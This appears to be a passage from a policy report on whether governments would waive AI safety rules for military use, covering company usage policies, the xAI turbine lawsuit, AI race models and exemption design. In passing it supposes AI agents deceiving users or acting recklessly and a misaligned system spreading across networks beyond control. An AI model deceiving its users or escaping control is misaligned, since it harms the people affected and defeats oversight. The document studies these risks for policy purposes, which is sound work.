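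Anthropic's usage policy for the military also became more permissive. In June 2024, the company first published exceptions for selected government agencies. These allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its military terms also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Much of the danger in a public chatbot comes from anonymous users, but agencies can check the identities and legal duties of Claude Gov's users, so these changes don't always mean that a developer has traded safety for military power. Civilian agencies can get similar relief because of the work they do, much as the EPA makes allowances for fire trucks. When commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

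That reasoning is weaker for dangers that come from the model itself. A user's security clearance doesn't indicate whether an AI agent will pursue a task recklessly or deceive that user. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Gov models had undergone the same safety testing as its other models, but it is less clear what rules they are trained to follow.

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and behavior it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version says it covers the company's "mainline, general-access" models, and that some models trained for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A spokesperson told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The public therefore cannot be sure that the published rules apply to a Claude model that analyzes intelligence.

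OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contains a short list of principles that the company says guide all deployments of its models. They include a commitment that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance or to create weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders can't easily check whether a classified deployment follows any published rule, but OpenAI has at least said that some of its rules apply there.

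No law required the safeguards that the companies removed, so no official had to waive anything. The removals are good evidence that developers will drop a model's refusals when a trusted government customer finds them a nuisance. They are much weaker evidence about a cap on training, because a company could not lift a cap for one customer by adjusting a filter or retraining a model to be more helpful.

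### The gas turbines at xAI's data center

Governments have also invoked defense needs to protect the buildings and power plants that AI depends on. The leading case involves Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also called SpaceXAI since it merged with SpaceX. It runs natural-gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, a nearby data center.

In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI installed and ran dozens of turbines without the required air permits, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Power plants normally need a permit that limits their pollution before they can be built. Mississippi regulators had let the turbines run without one because they were on trailers and so counted as mobile and temporary.

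In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit. It relied on a declaration by a Pentagon official and said the turbines power AI that the military uses. The department argued that the NAACP could not pursue the lawsuit over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. xAI later made a similar national-security argument while trying to get the case paused, telling the federal appeals court for the region that the military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting.

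The Justice Department was trying to end a citizen suit against xAI rather than waive the permit requirement. The Clean Air Act's waiver clauses would not have helped xAI much. The clause for federal facilities doesn't cover a private power plant, and the one Trump used for chemical plants and coke ovens lifts limits on toxic pollutants but not the requirement for a construction permit. If the Justice Department's argument had succeeded, that requirement would have stayed in force, but nobody would have been trying to enforce it against xAI.

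Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument in October. She let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes xAI's turbines, called citizen suits "an essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act. The history of the weapons plants supports that point. At Y-12 in Tennessee, the Energy Department denied for years that hazardous-waste law applied, until a private group's lawsuit established that it did.

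The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has the power to end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. If a higher court accepted that argument, it would weaken citizen suits under many environmental laws, including suits against military bases.

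Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the NAACP's lawsuit was going ahead at the beginning of November. Judge Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

The air permits regulate pollution and don't limit Grok's capabilities. Installing pollution controls would cost xAI money. An order to switch off the turbines would be more serious, because the data center would lose computing power until xAI found other electricity. Even then, the military's share of Grok's work is probably small enough to run elsewhere, since a trained model can run in any data center with suitable computers. The government would have a stronger argument if it showed that this plant was irreplaceable.

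The case shows how broadly a defense argument can be applied. Grok is a commercial product with millions of civilian users, and the turbines that power it are even further removed from any weapon. If military use of a model were enough to protect its power supply from pollution law, nearly every large AI company could claim the same protection, because most of them now sell to the Pentagon. So far the court has not ended the case on the basis of this argument.

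### AI data centers as defense facilities

President Trump's May 2025 order on reactors for national security directs the Energy Secretary to designate AI data centers as critical defense facilities if they are on Energy Department sites or operate in coordination with the department's facilities. The reactors and other equipment that power them would also count as defense infrastructure.

The designation comes from a grid security law. If the President declares an emergency, such as a cyberattack on the grid, the Energy Secretary can order utilities to take steps to keep designated facilities running. The designation gives a data center a better claim to electricity in a crisis but doesn't exempt its operator from air or water rules.

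Another part of the order, more relevant to safety, directs the Energy Secretary to use all available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on the department's land to power AI and other needs. The department can authorize some of these reactors itself, so a company might avoid civilian licensing by choosing the right site.

In July 2025 the department chose four sites for data centers and the power plants to run them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Three of them produced material for nuclear weapons, and the department is still cleaning them up. That October the Air Force offered companies land on five bases for data centers. The companies would own the buildings and could sell the computing to civilian customers, so a data center on defense land isn't necessarily doing defense work.

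## Would a capability penalty on AI be waived? The arguments on each side

No defense ministry has yet faced a rule that makes AI models themselves less capable, such as a cap on training, so a forecast has to start from the incentives of the people who would decide whether to waive such a rule.

### Why officials might grant a waiver

Rivalry with other countries would create much of the pressure for a waiver. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. By that measure, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure. The paper treats defeat by a stronger rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. Its formula leaves out the damage a misaligned system could do, so it could hardly favor a pause, but it may describe fairly well how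 officials think under pressure. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance has warned that pausing AI development to focus on safety could leave America "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The official who decides may have little to lose by granting a waiver. People will blame her at once if she refuses and a battle goes badly, but she will have left office if she agrees and the harm takes decades to appear, as the cleanup costs at Hanford did. The Pentagon also rewards speed. Under the Department of War's strategy, its AI office is to measure "deployment velocity" and rank many projects by speed and impact, while the public text sets no comparable measure for accidents. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas such as testing are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."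 An official who accepts this will see a waiver as a way to reduce the risk that safety testing creates.

Secrecy makes it harder to trace later harm to the decision that allowed it. Law professor Ashley Deeks calls AI in classified programs a "double black box" because outsiders can't see into the program and the AI itself is opaque, as Faiza Patel (2025) explains in a review of Deeks's book. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that secrecy can make officials sloppy and prone to groupthink, so they may misjudge the risk.

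### A worked illustration

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a law requires a safeguard that weakens a military model, and one official can waive it. She grants relief when

benefit > expected loss × her share of the loss.

The lost performance is worth $2 billion to the ministry, the amount it would have to spend on extra drones and crews to make up for it. Removing the safeguard raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which raises the expected loss by $10 billion. The official's share is the part of that loss she takes into account because it would hurt her ministry, her career or people she answers to.

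| Official's share of the loss | Loss she counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Grants relief |
| 20% | $2 billion | Could go either way |
| 50% | $5 billion | Refuses |
| 100% | $10 billion | Refuses |

An official who counts more than 20 percent of the expected loss would refuse the waiver, because the benefit is a fifth of that loss. An official who counts only 5 percent would grant it, even though the whole loss is five times the benefit, so the waiver would be bad for everyone else.

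However, an official can grant a waiver without ignoring the harm. If the performance were worth $12 billion, a waiver would make sense even if she counted the entire loss. The estimated probability matters as much as the share of the loss she counts. If she believed the safeguard reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and she would grant the waiver even if she counted all of it. Nobody can estimate the risk from an advanced AI model that precisely, so an official who wants to grant the waiver can honestly choose a low figure.

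### What models of technology races add

The illustration treats the benefit as fixed, but the benefit depends on what rivals do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first formal models of this problem. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

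*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Here *n* is the number of teams. Enmity, *e*, is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't care who wins. A high *µ* means winning depends mostly on skill, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

With two teams, full enmity and a *µ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Doubling *µ* or halving the enmity leads both to choose full safety. In this model, even rivals keep their safeguards if they would gain too little by removing them. A military might do the same if a safety rule barely reduced performance.

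*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. It considers three companies that each decide how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Each also wants to arrive early to improve its chance of winning a commercial prize.

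Gan compares what happens when the companies race, when one of the two reasons is absent, and when a common rule sets the same pace for all three:

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| Each counts the full hazard its own research adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps a company win the prize | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison between the rows is informative. The second row corresponds to raising the official's share to 100 percent in the illustration. That more than halves the danger, but much of it remains because each company still gains by beating the others. A military's rival is a foreign state, which domestic law can't bind. Making officials answer for the harm would therefore help, but probably less than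 an agreement with the rival would.

Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. He argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

In other models, fear of disaster can hold rivals back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the only stable outcome is for the leader to slow down and let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies, but they think the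 results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race toward superintelligence, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race, both pause out of self-interest. If they are less afraid of losing control, are nearly level and expect the winner to gain a great deal, both race. Under some conditions each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model still predicts racing under a wide range of conditions.

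The models differ on whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn how capable they are. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model keep watching each other and can respond. The newer assumption seems closer to how states behave over several years. If it is right, a secret military exemption would be especially harmful, because a rival that suspected one would have less reason to hold back.

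People in experiments also take risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those behind had more reason to gamble. Unsafe choices could persist even when participants themselves faced a substantial risk. This suggests that a country that thought it was behind would be quicker to waive a safeguard, though a simplified game can't show what a defense minister would do.

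### Why armed forces might keep the safeguard

Soldiers need equipment that works, and an unreliable AI system may harm its own side first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that lowering safety standards to win an AI race would endanger military personnel as well as civilians and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also argues that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that believing in one could lead militaries to skimp on testing and field unsafe systems.

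Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One pioneer, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb. They take this as evidence that a country can compete and still insist on strict safety limits. The history of the weapons plants only partly supports them, because those plants were self-regulated, while civilian reactors had to meet an outside regulator's standards.

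The reliability argument also supports testing requirements better than caps on training. A commander has good reason to want a targeting system tested, since he will see its mistakes. A cap is harder to justify to him, because a less capable model isn't necessarily more dependable. If a larger model worked well in every exercise and the danger was a rare loss of control, his experience would give him no reason to accept the cap.

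Rivals may accept mutual limits, which would remove much of the disadvantage of a capability penalty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

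The understanding between Trump and Xi is weak evidence that either country would accept less capable models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

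A safer design may also reduce capability only slightly, or even improve it. The armed forces accepted safer explosive in bombs, where an airplane could carry the extra weight, though not in the Navy's most tightly packed warhead. *The Military-Environmental Complex* (Light 2015) describes how the Defense Department reduced its demand for fossil fuels, as environmentalists wanted, partly to meet its own operational needs. A military might likewise want an AI safeguard that made a model follow orders more exactly.

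### How well past exemptions fit AI

Most pollution from exempt activities stayed near its source and built up slowly, so neighbors, states and judges had time to discover it and force changes. Some military AI failures would also be local, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle. But a misaligned system that spread across computer networks could do serious damage in many countries within days, before anyone could revoke the exemption that had allowed it.

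This difference makes the older cases an uncertain guide to what officials would do. A danger to the whole country would threaten the officials themselves and the forces they command, which should make them more cautious than people who approved a waste pit in a distant state. But officials would have to imagine a loss of control that had never happened, unlike pollution in a well, which can be measured, so a definite loss of performance may seem more real to them.

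An exemption for military AI could spread to civilian use, because the same general-purpose model can write a soldier's report and a student's essay. A weapons plant is easier to keep separate from civilian life. A company that trained a stronger model for the military would want to sell it to other customers, and thieves could copy it. Reactor licensing offers a mild precedent, since companies may now use test data from military reactors to support a civilian license. Khlaaf and Myers West note that military safety standards can also become precedents for civilian ones.

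Limits on civilian AI could also weaken the models the military uses, even if the law exempted defense. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton 2025), an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by PrimerAI, calls the boundaries of defense exemptions "porous" at best. Even if a cap applied only to the civilian market, a defense ministry that wanted a stronger model might have to pay the full cost of training it. The military could then be left with weaker models, at least until the ministry asked for that money.

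Defense may also account for a larger share of the risk from AI than of the pollution from trucks. Army trucks are a small fraction of the trucks on American roads, so exempting them from exhaust limits preserved most of the benefit to air quality. If a cap on AI is meant to prevent loss of control, exempting even one military model could defeat the purpose of the law.

The military would also have a stronger reason to ask for a waiver. Clean diesel engines would have made its trucks worse, but no general expected trucks to decide a war. Officials who think AI could decide one will care much more about losing performance than they did in any of the earlier cases. So far, though, the military is a modest customer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth only a small fraction of the business the company says it lost in its dispute with the Pentagon.

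Some of these differences make a waiver more likely and others make it less likely, but on balance a cap that bound only one country would face more pressure for a waiver than any rule in the older cases. It would reduce performance in every military use of AI, and the armed forces could not work around it as they did with hangar sprinklers or closed areas of ocean. A cap that a rival had also verifiably accepted would be much more likely to survive.

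### Designing an exemption

Legislators who expect pressure for relief could write an exemption with conditions instead of excluding defense altogether. The first condition might be a time limit. Pollution laws usually allow exemptions of a year, but AI changes fast enough to justify six months. When the waiver expired, an official would have to show that the military still needed it. But a model that a company trained above the cap under the waiver would still exist after the waiver expired. The law would have to say whether the military must delete the model, lock it away or obtain a new waiver to keep using it.

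Requiring a named decision-maker, preferably outside the office that wants the system, would make it clear whom to blame and so, in the illustration, raise the official's share of the loss. Congress would have to put the requirement in a statute, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's internal rules. Lawmakers have shown some willingness to do this. The House and Senate committee versions of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 both told the department to develop AI governance frameworks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. But having to sign does little to restrain someone who doesn't fear the consequences. Trump signed all the air-pollution exemptions of 2025 himself, and a president near the end of a term may leave office long before any harm appears.

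An independent regulator with security clearances could check the technical claims behind a request by testing the model with and without the safeguard. It could refuse relief if the loss of performance was small or the danger too great. Britain's military aviation regulator shows that such a body can have real power even inside a defense ministry. The main objection is that the regulator could wrongly delay a system that troops needed in a war, and soldiers might die because of a risk that never materialized. An emergency override would answer that objection but give the military a way around the regulator, so the law would need to keep any override short and require the regulator to review it afterwards.

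Reports to the legislature would show its members how often officials granted waivers and why. A useful report would give the measured loss of performance, the estimated risk and the reasons for rejecting other solutions. But much of this would be secret. A few members might read it in a secure room, unable to discuss it with voters or outside experts, and a report alone would not stop a waiver. The law could require a public count of waivers and make longer ones lapse unless the legislature approved them, although a legislature that feared a foreign rival might approve them all.

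Limits on civilian reuse would restrict an exempt model to secured military systems, and the company would have to meet the full civilian rules before offering it to anyone else. This would protect the public from the exempt model itself, but the company could still build civilian models with methods its engineers learned on the project, or train them on the exempt model's answers. Inspectors might find a copy of the exempt model on an unauthorized computer, but they would have a much harder time proving that a civilian model used ideas from it.
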